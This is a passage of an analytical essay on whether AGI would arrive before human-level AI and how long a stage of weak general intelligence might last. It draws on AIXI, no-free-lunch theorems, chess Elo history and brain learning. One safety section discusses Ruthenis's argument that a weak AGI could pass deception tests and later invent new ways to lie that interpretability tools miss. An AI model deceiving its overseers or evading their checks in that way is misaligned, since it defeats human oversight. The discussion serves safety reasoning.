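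Moravec was right that mathematics would be easier for AI than movement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent mathematics by AI, including hundreds of manuscripts generated in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. But he also placed social interaction among the hardest abilities, alongside movement, and at least conversation has turned out to be easier than he expected, since language models learned it well before robots could do housework. Robots are improving too. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a personal site that tracks AI milestones, describes it as controlling whole humanoid robots. Moravec's paradox is a reasonable guide to which abilities AI will be slow to gain, but it could be wrong about any particular one.

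### A human-level machine would be better than human

If abilities develop at different speeds, the first machine to match people at all of them will be far better than people at many. The forecasting project AI Impacts (2014) makes this point on its page about the meaning of "human-level AI". Its co-founder Grace (2015) repeats it in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointing out that a human-level AI built at the time would have been much better than people at arithmetic. Most of us would call a machine at least as good as people at everything extremely superhuman, although the phrase "human-level" suggests one that competes with people on equal terms.

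The twenty-year example shows roughly how large this effect is. When the last ability reaches human level, at around year 19, the other nineteen will have reached it about nine and a half years earlier on average. Most tasks leave much room for improvement beyond human level, but a few have a low ceiling, so some of these abilities may not have improved in that time. For example, no AI can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because people can learn to play it perfectly.

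This makes it easier to believe that AGI will come first. Matching a person at everything is a very demanding goal, though it sounds modest, and a general machine could be better than people at most things for years without reaching it. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while still weaker than people at others.

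Some definitions make human-level AI even harder to achieve by including cost. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts distinguishes this from a machine that can reproduce human abilities at any cost, such as ten billion dollars a year. Grace thinks the expensive version could plausibly arrive years earlier.

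Human-level AI is much easier to achieve on a looser reading, where "human-level" only means competitive with a person overall and some superhuman talents can make up for some missing skills. AI Impacts rejects this reading because it's hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman. AI Impacts also gives harder cases, such as an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. On a strict reading, that AI is still not human-level at cutting hair.

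### Is a general learner simpler to build?

A different argument for AGI coming first is that one general learner may be simpler than thousands of separate skills. Its best example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

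$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be AIXI's environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. Given the agent's actions $a$, the program produces observations $o$ and rewards $r$. AIXI discards every program whose output doesn't match what it has seen so far, and weights the rest by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. If it has seen 1, 0, 1, 0, it discards "always 1" but keeps both "keep alternating" and "alternate a thousand times and then stop". The last program is longer, so it gets less weight. AIXI then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan through its last step, $m$, and takes the first action of the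 best plan.

The formula contains nothing specific to chess, language or walking. But a short description can still be impossible to run, so the formula's simplicity doesn't show that generality is easier to achieve than human skills.

AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no computer can tell in general which ones those are. Some uncomputable things can be approached by a program that keeps revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI could be approached this way, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard version can't be if it plans for an unlimited future. Part of the trouble is that no procedure can always determine whether two actions are equally good, even though either will do when they are. An agent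 that settles for coming within a small margin of the best result avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter showed how to define one that a computer can approach in this way.

Even that is far from a usable program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of the theory, describes this kind of convergence as extremely slow and proposes a version of AIXI with a limit on computing time. Hutter calls this version still intractable. It considers only programs up to a certain length, but there are about $10^{30}$ possible programs of just 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of text.

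Practical approximations of AIXI have to give up much of its generality. The best one that Hutter describes, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers a limited class of statistical patterns instead of all programs, and samples possible futures instead of searching them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. That's impressive for one program, but a very small part of what AIXI would do in theory.

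A powerful learner also cannot be arbitrarily simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For example, a program might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. We can defeat it by making each digit the opposite of its guess. This produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple sequence that the program gets wrong every time. The same method defeats any predictor that a computer can run, and the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor. So a program that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

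This is a strong objection to a tiny, all-powerful learner, but not to a moderately large one. Legg also proved that predictors of roughly the required size exist if they have unlimited time and data. A program of a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, could in principle learn every sequence with a complexity of up to nearly a million bits. Computing time seems to be a much bigger obstacle than program length.

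I would not put much weight on simplicity as a reason to expect AGI first.

A learning method can be much shorter to describe than the skills it produces, so engineers may not have to program those skills one by one. But we can't infer from a short description how much computing or experience the method needs, or whether it will reach a beginner's level at everything long before it reaches an expert's.

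### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorems lead some researchers to doubt that a general learner is possible. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), the basic idea is that every learner fails on some tasks at which other learners succeed.

To see how one of these theorems works, suppose each of three objects has a hidden label, 0 or 1. A learner sees that the first two labels are 1 and has to guess the third. If all eight combinations of labels are equally likely, the third label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any guess has a 50% chance of being right. No learner can beat a coin toss on labels it hasn't seen, on average across all possible problems.

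The no free lunch theorem is correct, but it averages over a huge number of problems that look like random noise. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of digits can be shortened by even 20 bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are very different, because real data contains patterns that make it easy to compress. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems at once. To test this, the researchers turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still found real patterns in the data.

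The theorem can't rule out useful general learning, because it would apply to people too, and people learn many different things. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to make a more modest claim, that with limited energy and computing power, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that spreads itself over many. They therefore argue against using the same AI to predict how proteins fold and to do laundry. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can hurt performance when they compete for space in the same network.

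This doesn't count against AGI coming first. If there is a trade-off between breadth and skill, a general machine will tend to be worse at each task than a specialist with the same resources. People have had a very long time to specialise in some of the tasks on the list, so an early general machine might well be worse than them at those tasks, making it an infrahuman general intelligence.

### What if people are not general?

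All of these arguments depend on people being general, or at least general enough to set the standard. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejects this because he counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By that definition people aren't general, since computers can already do things that no unaided person seems able to learn, such as estimating someone's age and sex from a picture of their retina or working out a password from the sound of typing. Human-level AI would then be a lower bar than AGI, and would come first unless the two arrived together.

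One of his examples comes from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve in infancy and reconnecting its roughly one million fibres in a random order, so that the brain gets all the same information but neighbouring points of an image no longer arrive side by side. He is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain learns quickly by relying on neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. A learner that didn't rely on this would be unaffected by the scrambling, but it would probably take longer to learn ordinary vision.

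Yampolskiy's standard may be impossible to meet. By Legg's argument, any predictor that can run on a computer fails on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly, so no machine could learn everything that other machines can learn. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, but the theorems apply to the whole system, including the rule for choosing. He limits AGI to what an agent can learn efficiently, which may help, but he doesn't say how efficiently. If no machine can qualify as AGI, human-level AI would come first only because AGI is impossible.

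He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that this settles the debate about how quickly one would follow the other. This conclusion follows from his definition of AGI, so it can't be used to predict how fast real machines will improve.

LeCun defends a similar view of people. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he calls human generality "simply an illusion", because we can only think of problems we can imagine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly by distinguishing general from universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* describes. Hassabis thinks brains are "extremely general" because a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that real people have very little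 time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides could be right, because they compare people with different things. People are very narrow compared with the set of all possible problems, but very broad compared with chimpanzees or chess programs. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, and that "human-level" has no clear meaning because people differ so much. But AGI in the sense used here requires only a wide range of abilities, which nobody in this debate denies people have.

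Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, not by how many it already has. They prefer this to other definitions because they think a good goal has to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition is not achievable, since no machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also think definitions based on matching people aren't really about generality.

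SAI doesn't require testing a machine on every existing task, but testers would still have to choose which new skills to measure and how well the system must learn them. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what counts as useful. They object to the word "general", but what they describe is very close to generality as the ability to learn. A newly built SAI might not have learned any jobs yet, and could be worse than people at nearly all of them. In that respect it resembles a child machine, and it could exist before any machine had matched people at everything.

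### Whether "everything" includes learning

The order depends on whether human-level AI must be able to learn new things as well as people do. People can take up an occupation that didn't exist when they were born, or learn a newly invented game. A machine that matched them at this would have at least a human range of learning, so it would be an AGI by any standard that counts people as general. In that case, human-level AI could not come before AGI, although the two could arrive together.

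If the list contains only existing tasks, either AGI or human-level AI could come first. Suppose again that a machine has a 12% chance of matching people at twenty fixed tasks by some year, and an 82% chance of meeting the lower standard on all of them. Suppose AGI also requires the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, which has only a 10% chance of existing by then. If learning is independent of the rest, the chance of AGI is 82% of 10%, or about 8%. Human-level AI on the fixed list is then more likely than AGI, because learning is the ability least likely to exist by then.

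Chollet's objection to benchmarks makes this a realistic possibility. As Krakauer summarises it, developers can use enough training data to make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. A company could in principle do this for every task on a fixed list, though it would be harder for a list of real jobs, since most of them involve some learning.

Definitions that require a high level of skill but permit some gaps also allow either AGI or human-level AI to come first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last for months. A machine that matched typical workers at every such task might be an expert at too few of them to count as AGI, while one that was an expert at nearly all of them might qualify as AGI but still fall short of human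 level at a few.

| What AGI means | What human-level AI means | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of problems, at any level | Matching people at everything, including learning new things | AGI, or both together |
| A wide range, including the ability to learn new tasks | Matching people at a fixed list of tasks | Either |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The same | They are one milestone |
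| Expert performance at most non-physical work (METR) | Matching typical workers at all non-physical work | Either |
| Learning anything that any agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | Matching people at everything | Human-level AI, or both together |
| Able to learn to exceed people at any human task, which Goldfeder and colleagues call SAI, not AGI | Matching people at a fixed list of tasks | Either |

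Even in the first row, the definitions determine only the order of arrival. AGI could come decades before human-level AI or on the same day, depending on how closely the general ability to learn is tied to the specialised abilities that people also have.

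## Would there be a stage of weak general intelligence, and how long would it last?

If AGI comes before human-level AI, there will be a period in which machines are general but people still outperform them at many things. How long it lasts depends largely on what generality consists of. Some researchers think generality comes from a central set of abilities, so a machine that acquires them will quickly get better at almost everything. Others think it is a large collection of separate abilities, which machines will acquire a few at a time.

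### Humans and chimpanzees

The main evidence for a central set of abilities is the difference between people and chimpanzees. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the two brains have very similar structures, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that people have no extra "engineering" module. The human brain is three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently, yet people have been to the moon. Natural selection can't have added rocketry, calculus and accountancy to the brain one by one, because our distant ancestors did none of them. It must have improved something that helps with all three.

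Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees within a few million years of splitting from them, which is fast by evolutionary standards. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo calls this an "intuitively compelling argument" that AI might speed up in the same way. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a more cautious passage, which says only that the gap "lightly suggests a critical threshold", as when fitting the last gear makes a machine far more powerful.

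*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises an influential reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Evolution selects for fitness, and greater intelligence is only sometimes a by-product. Chimpanzees are bad at engineering partly because evolution didn't select them for it. AI companies select for useful reasoning, so a machine with a chimpanzee's raw ability could be far more useful than a chimpanzee. We should therefore expect many useful machines between that level and ours.

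Culture may also explain part of the gap. A male chimpanzee might see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer would see more than 300. People also have language, so each generation can start from what the last one knew. If this accumulation of knowledge caused the rapid rise, a language model is unlikely to repeat it, because it starts with most of the written record. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on their site that, for this reason, language and science may not be thresholds for AI. But many other animals learn by copying their elders and none has built a civilisation, so something about human brains still needs explaining. It could be one new algorithm or twenty modest improvements, and we can't work out which from the comparison with chimpanzees.

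### An algorithm that a system has or lacks

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks general intelligence is one algorithm. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, the universality of ordinary computers. A device that falls just short of it can't run every program, however much memory and time it has. Ruthenis also points to probability theory, where a few simple requirements fix the rules of correct reasoning and any departure from them leads to serious errors. By analogy, there may be only one way to be generally intelligent.

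In Ruthenis's account, the algorithm lets a mind build a model of something unfamiliar and use it to reach a goal. People do this by grouping details into larger units, such as treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. Each new unit follows its own rules (a ball behaves nothing like its particles), but people can learn to reason about it. No agent can keep the whole world in mind at once, so any agent that has to deal with it needs this ability. People run out of working memory, but Ruthenis treats that as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can ease.

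Language models look like a counterexample because they can use words they have presumably never seen. If you tell one that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. Ruthenis argues that the model has a template for equations with a blank for the variable's name, as well as more abstract templates for whole kinds of mathematics, philosophy or fiction. On this account, the model can fill in the blanks in an enormous number of ways, but it can gain new templates only through training.

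If general intelligence were like Turing-completeness, a machine could have all of it and still be nearly useless for decades, as a commenter on the essay noticed. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour according to their own colour and that of their two neighbours, is Turing-complete, so it can in principle run anything a supercomputer can, but too slowly for anyone to use. The commenter wondered whether neural networks had crossed the threshold for general intelligence by 1995.

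Ruthenis accepts part of this. The general component might start with very little computing power, and older habits might usually override it. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. So even a binary view allows for a weak stage. Ruthenis's claim that this stage would be short needs a separate argument.

### A collection that grows by degrees

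On the opposing view, generality may be just a collection of specific capabilities. Suppose a bundle of narrow programs did everything an AI company wants from AGI, such as mathematics, long projects and automated research. Like the bundle that covered Nilsson's jobs, it might still be unable to adapt to new problems or carry skills from one field to another. But adapting and transferring skills are specific capabilities too, and could be added to the list of what the company wants.

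But the ability to transfer skills adds other items to the bag. Suppose one system has 1,000 skills and no transfer, while another has 100 skills and can extend each to one neighbouring skill. After one round, the second system has 200 skills. If it can extend the new skills in the same way, it will have 1,600 after four rounds, well ahead of the first. If transfer stops after the first round, it will never catch up. A bag of capabilities is a fair description of the first system, but it omits the second system's ability to extend its skills, which is the most important fact about it.

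Even so, some systems can extend their skills further than others, and *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, says that generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could also learn chess and Atari games, but they couldn't fetch milk from the shop. The page compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town and could help to plan another town's streets. The page therefore judges generality by how much a system can learn.

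Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless expect AI to cross thresholds, because a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. Their example is nuclear fission. If there are 100 neutrons and each generation is 99% as large as the one before, there will almost certainly be none left after 1,000 generations. If each generation is 101% as large, there will be about two million. A little more uranium is enough to raise the ratio from 99% to 101%, and the physics is the same in both cases.

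### What each view predicts

Ruthenis thinks the weak stage could last only a few steps of a single training run, because language models already have far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need. Once training produced the general algorithm, it could grow very quickly, and the system might pass human level before anyone recognised it as general.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects something similar for different reasons. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it have to fit in a small genome, and the same design has produced farming, science and computers. Byrnes guesses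 that once somebody discovers an AI version, going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most a year for a team of thirty. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of work between the same two points.

On the gradual view, this stage would last much longer. If a system takes twenty years to get from beginner to expert at each ability, and starts on some abilities later than others, it will spend more than twenty years better than people at some things and worse at others. Everyone would be able to see this. The prediction depends heavily on the twenty-year figure, for which there is some historical evidence.

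### How long AI took to cross the human range

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that computers took about four decades to go from beating beginners at chess to beating the world champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) put the figure at 49 years, because its end point required programs to have overtaken the best human rating as well as won a famous match. AI Impacts has made similar estimates for other tasks.

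| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Backgammon | Weak to superhuman | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best human on record. Programs went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or some 43 points a year on average. A 43-point advantage means scoring about 56% against an opponent, so each year's best program would have only slightly outplayed the last. (The 1957 figure comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, and another graph has a machine above 1000 by about 1950.)

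This is good evidence that the distance between a beginner and a champion can be large for a machine. Yudkowsky had pictured the human range as a narrow band on a scale that also includes mice, and expected AI to cross that band almost at once. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls Grace's evidence against this "overall very convincing". But the post also shows that the time measured depends heavily on the starting level. Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children with a heavy handicap to beating everyone, but only about six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion.

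Chess may also be a poor guide to general intelligence, because a general AI that learned as brains do could go from beginner to champion much faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling in computing power. From the relation between brain size and intelligence in people, Grace very roughly estimates that human brains would gain about 300. At that rate, a machine could cross the 2,100 points from beginner to champion in seven doublings, instead of the 35 to 70 a chess program would need from hardware alone. She doesn't put much trust in the 300, which rests partly on a guess in a book about chess talent.

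According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers needed over 14 years to match an untrained person at classifying photographs, and then only 3 to match a trained one. In chess, by contrast, the first complete program was already about as good as a beginner. The width of the human range evidently varies by task. A general system might also improve at many tasks together, whereas specialists spent those 49 years on chess. Grace answers that adding up many skills, each of which improves slowly and at a different time, shouldn't produce a sudden jump in the total. That seems right if the skills are separate, but the two sides disagree about whether they are.

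### The record of language models

Progress in language models up to 2026 seems to fit the gradual view better, though it has been much faster than progress in chess. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says AI has got "a bit more useful every month for years". METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete has followed a fairly smooth exponential curve. In mathematics, models have publicly passed through many steps between school contests and hard research problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compares their earlier results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, to starting an ambitious college course. In February 2026 models solved over half of the ten research questions in the First Proof challenge, which the magazine compares to finishing graduate school. Willison (2026)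 reports that by August an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade.

Defenders of the sharp view have had to adjust. In March 2025 Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that language models would get better at particular tasks without becoming much more generally intelligent, and that their agents would keep failing on complex software. The essay argued that models had no seed of generality, because the crude agents of early 2023 would have brought it out. Ruthenis didn't expect AI to solve mathematics, and wrote that doing so "might invalidate the rest" of the predictions.

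The prediction about software has not held up well. In February 2026 the podcast host Liron, a lifelong software engineer, said in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he had nearly stopped reading his own code, because an agent could do in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. The mathematical results are also well beyond what the essay led readers to expect, though "solved" is too strong a word for mathematics as a whole. Because a computer can check a proof, these results are weaker evidence against Ruthenis's other claim, that training by trial and error won't carry over to work that is hard to check. Tests in unfamiliar settings are better evidence on that claim.

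Byrnes acknowledged to Liron that he had been wrong to say language models would "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued either, yet nobody expects one to start a company. He now says language models will never match the human brain at certain abilities, especially in areas far from their training data. He conceded that if he had been made to guess how capable they would become, he would probably have been surprised by the result, but he still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them.

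This answer makes the record of language models almost irrelevant to his prediction, because if they don't have the core, their steady progress can't show how fast something with the core would improve. Its weakness is that it would fit nearly any progress short of full human ability. It also assumes that well-funded companies have so far missed a powerful method. Byrnes replies that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time.

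Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) argues that a "new paradigm" leading to AGI would very likely still use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning too. The post lists the main discoveries on the way to current models, including the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If the missing discovery is about as big as one of those, it could be another step in the same series rather than an abrupt break.

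The length of the weak stage depends a lot on whether language models already count as general. If they do, the stage has lasted for years, and Ruthenis was wrong to predict that nobody would have time to notice it, though Ruthenis allowed in 2023 that people might be "staring right at" a weak AGI without recognising it. If language models don't count, the stage hasn't begun, and their history is only indirect evidence about how long it would last.

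### Would weak general systems give useful warning?

A long weak stage would be valuable for safety. Researchers could look for deception or attempts to gain power in machines too weak to do much harm, find out which remedies worked, and correct their mistakes before machines became dangerous.

Ruthenis thinks researchers would mostly learn the wrong lessons from a weak AGI, because it would still get nearly all of its behaviour from its older, specialised parts. If they found and removed the part of a network that produced lies, the system would pass their tests. But once its general component was strong enough to invent new ways of thinking, it could invent a new way to lie, which a tool that looked for the old part would miss. Ruthenis does see some value in stopping a training run the moment general intelligence appears and studying the result, but that would require much better tools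 for reading a network's internal workings than researchers had in 2023.

Testers might try to recognise a weak AGI from its behaviour by training a model only on what people knew by some date, then checking whether it could make the discoveries that followed. If they chose discoveries from the next few months, the model might succeed just by combining two known ideas from distant fields that no single scientist happened to know. If they asked for everything discovered from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, and a model that passed might already be dangerous. A suitable test would fall somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. It seems more promising to remove one whole field from the training data and give the model the problems that led people to invent it, because this would at least rule out remembered answers.

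A simpler objection to Ruthenis is that people have general intelligence on this account, and most of them couldn't take over the world. If the jump in ability ended at or below human level, researchers could stop there and experiment. Ruthenis answers that they wouldn't know they had reached AGI, so they would keep training. That is a reason to increase a model's power in small steps and repeat the safety tests at each one. Small steps help much more if generality comes in degrees, because a method that is starting to fail should then show signs before it fails completely.

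Even a long and visible stage of weak general intelligence would not help if people spent it waiting. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against delaying until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, since little time might remain by then. They compare this to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken "when they're halfway to the moon". On their view, hominids took millions of years to get halfway and two days to do the rest.

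### Human level as a danger line

The same concern leads some people to replace "human-level" as a safety threshold with the specific capabilities that would matter, such as speeding up AI research, threatening to seize power, pursuing goals of its own or transforming the economy. An AI could probably do any of these while still being worse than people at something, such as recognising faces or telling jokes. Those weaknesses would be reassuring only if doing harm required those abilities.

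Machines can also make up for a weakness with a strength. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition than their opponents, but they could search far more moves. Go programs that beat the best professionals later lost to much weaker players who had found a blind spot. Such a blind spot therefore doesn't prove that a program can't beat a champion.

A single human-level threshold isn't enough to judge AI's effects, because AI could have a large effect before reaching that level and may not have one when it does. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work of research almost instantly, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research will go about five times as fast, although the AI can't completely replace a single researcher. Somebody waiting for full automation would miss this increase. On the other hand, an AI that was exactly as good as one researcher, and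 no cheaper or faster, would add only as much as hiring another person.

The strongest reply is that dangerous capabilities may not be separable. Ruthenis compares hoping for an AGI that can engineer nanotechnology but can't deceive to hoping for an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If one general ability underlies research, planning and deception, a system that reaches a dangerous level in one may be very close to it in the others, and a list of separate tests could make the system seem safer than it is. Any list will also leave out dangers nobody has thought of.

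This is a good reason to treat progress on one capability as a warning about the rest, and to measure how quickly a system learns things that aren't on the list. But it does little to justify "human-level" as the threshold, because if the abilities are so closely connected, waiting for the slowest of them to match people would be an especially bad policy.

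## What does it mean to learn from scratch?

A general system has to learn things that nobody prepared it for, so what it starts with matters. People use "from scratch" to describe at least three different starting points.

Learning from scratch can mean starting without human data, without pretrained weights, or without knowledge of the task. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. A neural network starts without pretrained weights when its weights are random numbers. A person learning an unfamiliar board game starts without knowledge of the task.

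A learner can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as the table shows. For a brain, "weights" means the strengths of connections between neurons, the nearest equivalent.

| Learner | No human data? | No pretrained weights? | No knowledge of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn child | Yes, though it soon starts learning from people | Disputed | Mostly, apart from a few inborn notions |
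| Adult meeting a new game | No | No, the brain holds decades of learning | Yes, though similar games help |
| AlphaZero before its first game | Yes | Yes | No, its programmers supplied the rules |
| Trained language model meeting a new game | No | No | Yes, if its training text contained nothing like the game |

The adult and the language model get the same three answers, and AlphaZero gets the opposite ones.

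### Which parts of a brain start out useless

People disagree about whether a newborn's brain learns from scratch. Byrnes proposes an answer in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on brain-like AGI that he began in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He defines part of a brain as learning from scratch if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until that part has learned something during the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random weights fits this definition, and so does a new flash drive, because it holds nothing useful until somebody saves a file on it.

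This leaves room for much inborn structure. Genes can fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. Even if 50,000 patches of cortex had 50,000 different learning rules, Byrnes would still say that the cortex learned from scratch, although he doubts that it is so varied. In *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he described inborn wiring as a disposition to learn some patterns more readily than others, which the brain "still has to learn". The learning doesn't have to be about the outside world. He imagines a bird that is born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It could teach itself to sing by trial and error, and we would still be right to call its song innate.

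Byrnes thinks the definition fits the cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum and the cerebellum. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about another 10%. He used to put the total at 96%, but lowered it to "more than 90%" in 2024 after taking the thalamus and pallidum off the list. The main exceptions are the brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run.

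Part of Byrnes's evidence is the uniformity of the cortex. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain how such similar tissue handles vision, language and planning, just as one type of neural network can learn to produce text, images or music. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in random combinations. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the results have to learn what they mean. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, which is at most about a sixth of a bit for each granule cell. That is too little to specify each cell's wiring separately, but a short rule could still wire them all in some regular way. Byrnes's better evidence for randomness is that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring.

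### Objections from inborn structure

Many psychologists think babies are born with more than this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, collected some of the evidence in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Newborns can tell speech from artificial sounds that closely match it, and fetuses late in pregnancy respond differently to upright and upside-down faces.

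Byrnes would ask whether any such result is real, whether the baby learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain produces it. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or just stick out their own at anything interesting. Babies may also learn some behaviours in the womb, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. His hypothesis allows for a brainstem that recognises faces at birth. Only unlearned, useful behaviour from the cortex, striatum or cerebellum would count against it.

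A commenter on his post offered evidence of that kind. When experimenters keep an animal's eyelids closed so that it never sees anything, cells in its visual cortex still respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before an animal first opens its eyes. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes does.

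That answer supports Byrnes, because it suggests that even this part of the cortex needs something to learn from. But it also makes his distinction less useful. If genes produce the waves and the waves train the cortex, then genes have put content into the cortex indirectly. The commenter pointed out that a learning rule could, in principle, set every connection to its adult value in its first step. Such a brain would learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition, but we would hardly say it had started with nothing. It is also unclear when a brain counts as "initialised", because it grows, produces activity and rewires itself at the same time. The commenter suggested dates ranging from the formation of the neural tube to graduation from college.

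This is less of a problem for a computer program, because somebody decides when training starts. Byrnes mainly wants to know whether code that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter agreed that it might.

### Working out how to do something new

In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes identifies general intelligence with the ability to work out how to do new things. He doesn't think starting empty makes a system an AGI, since a flash drive also starts empty.

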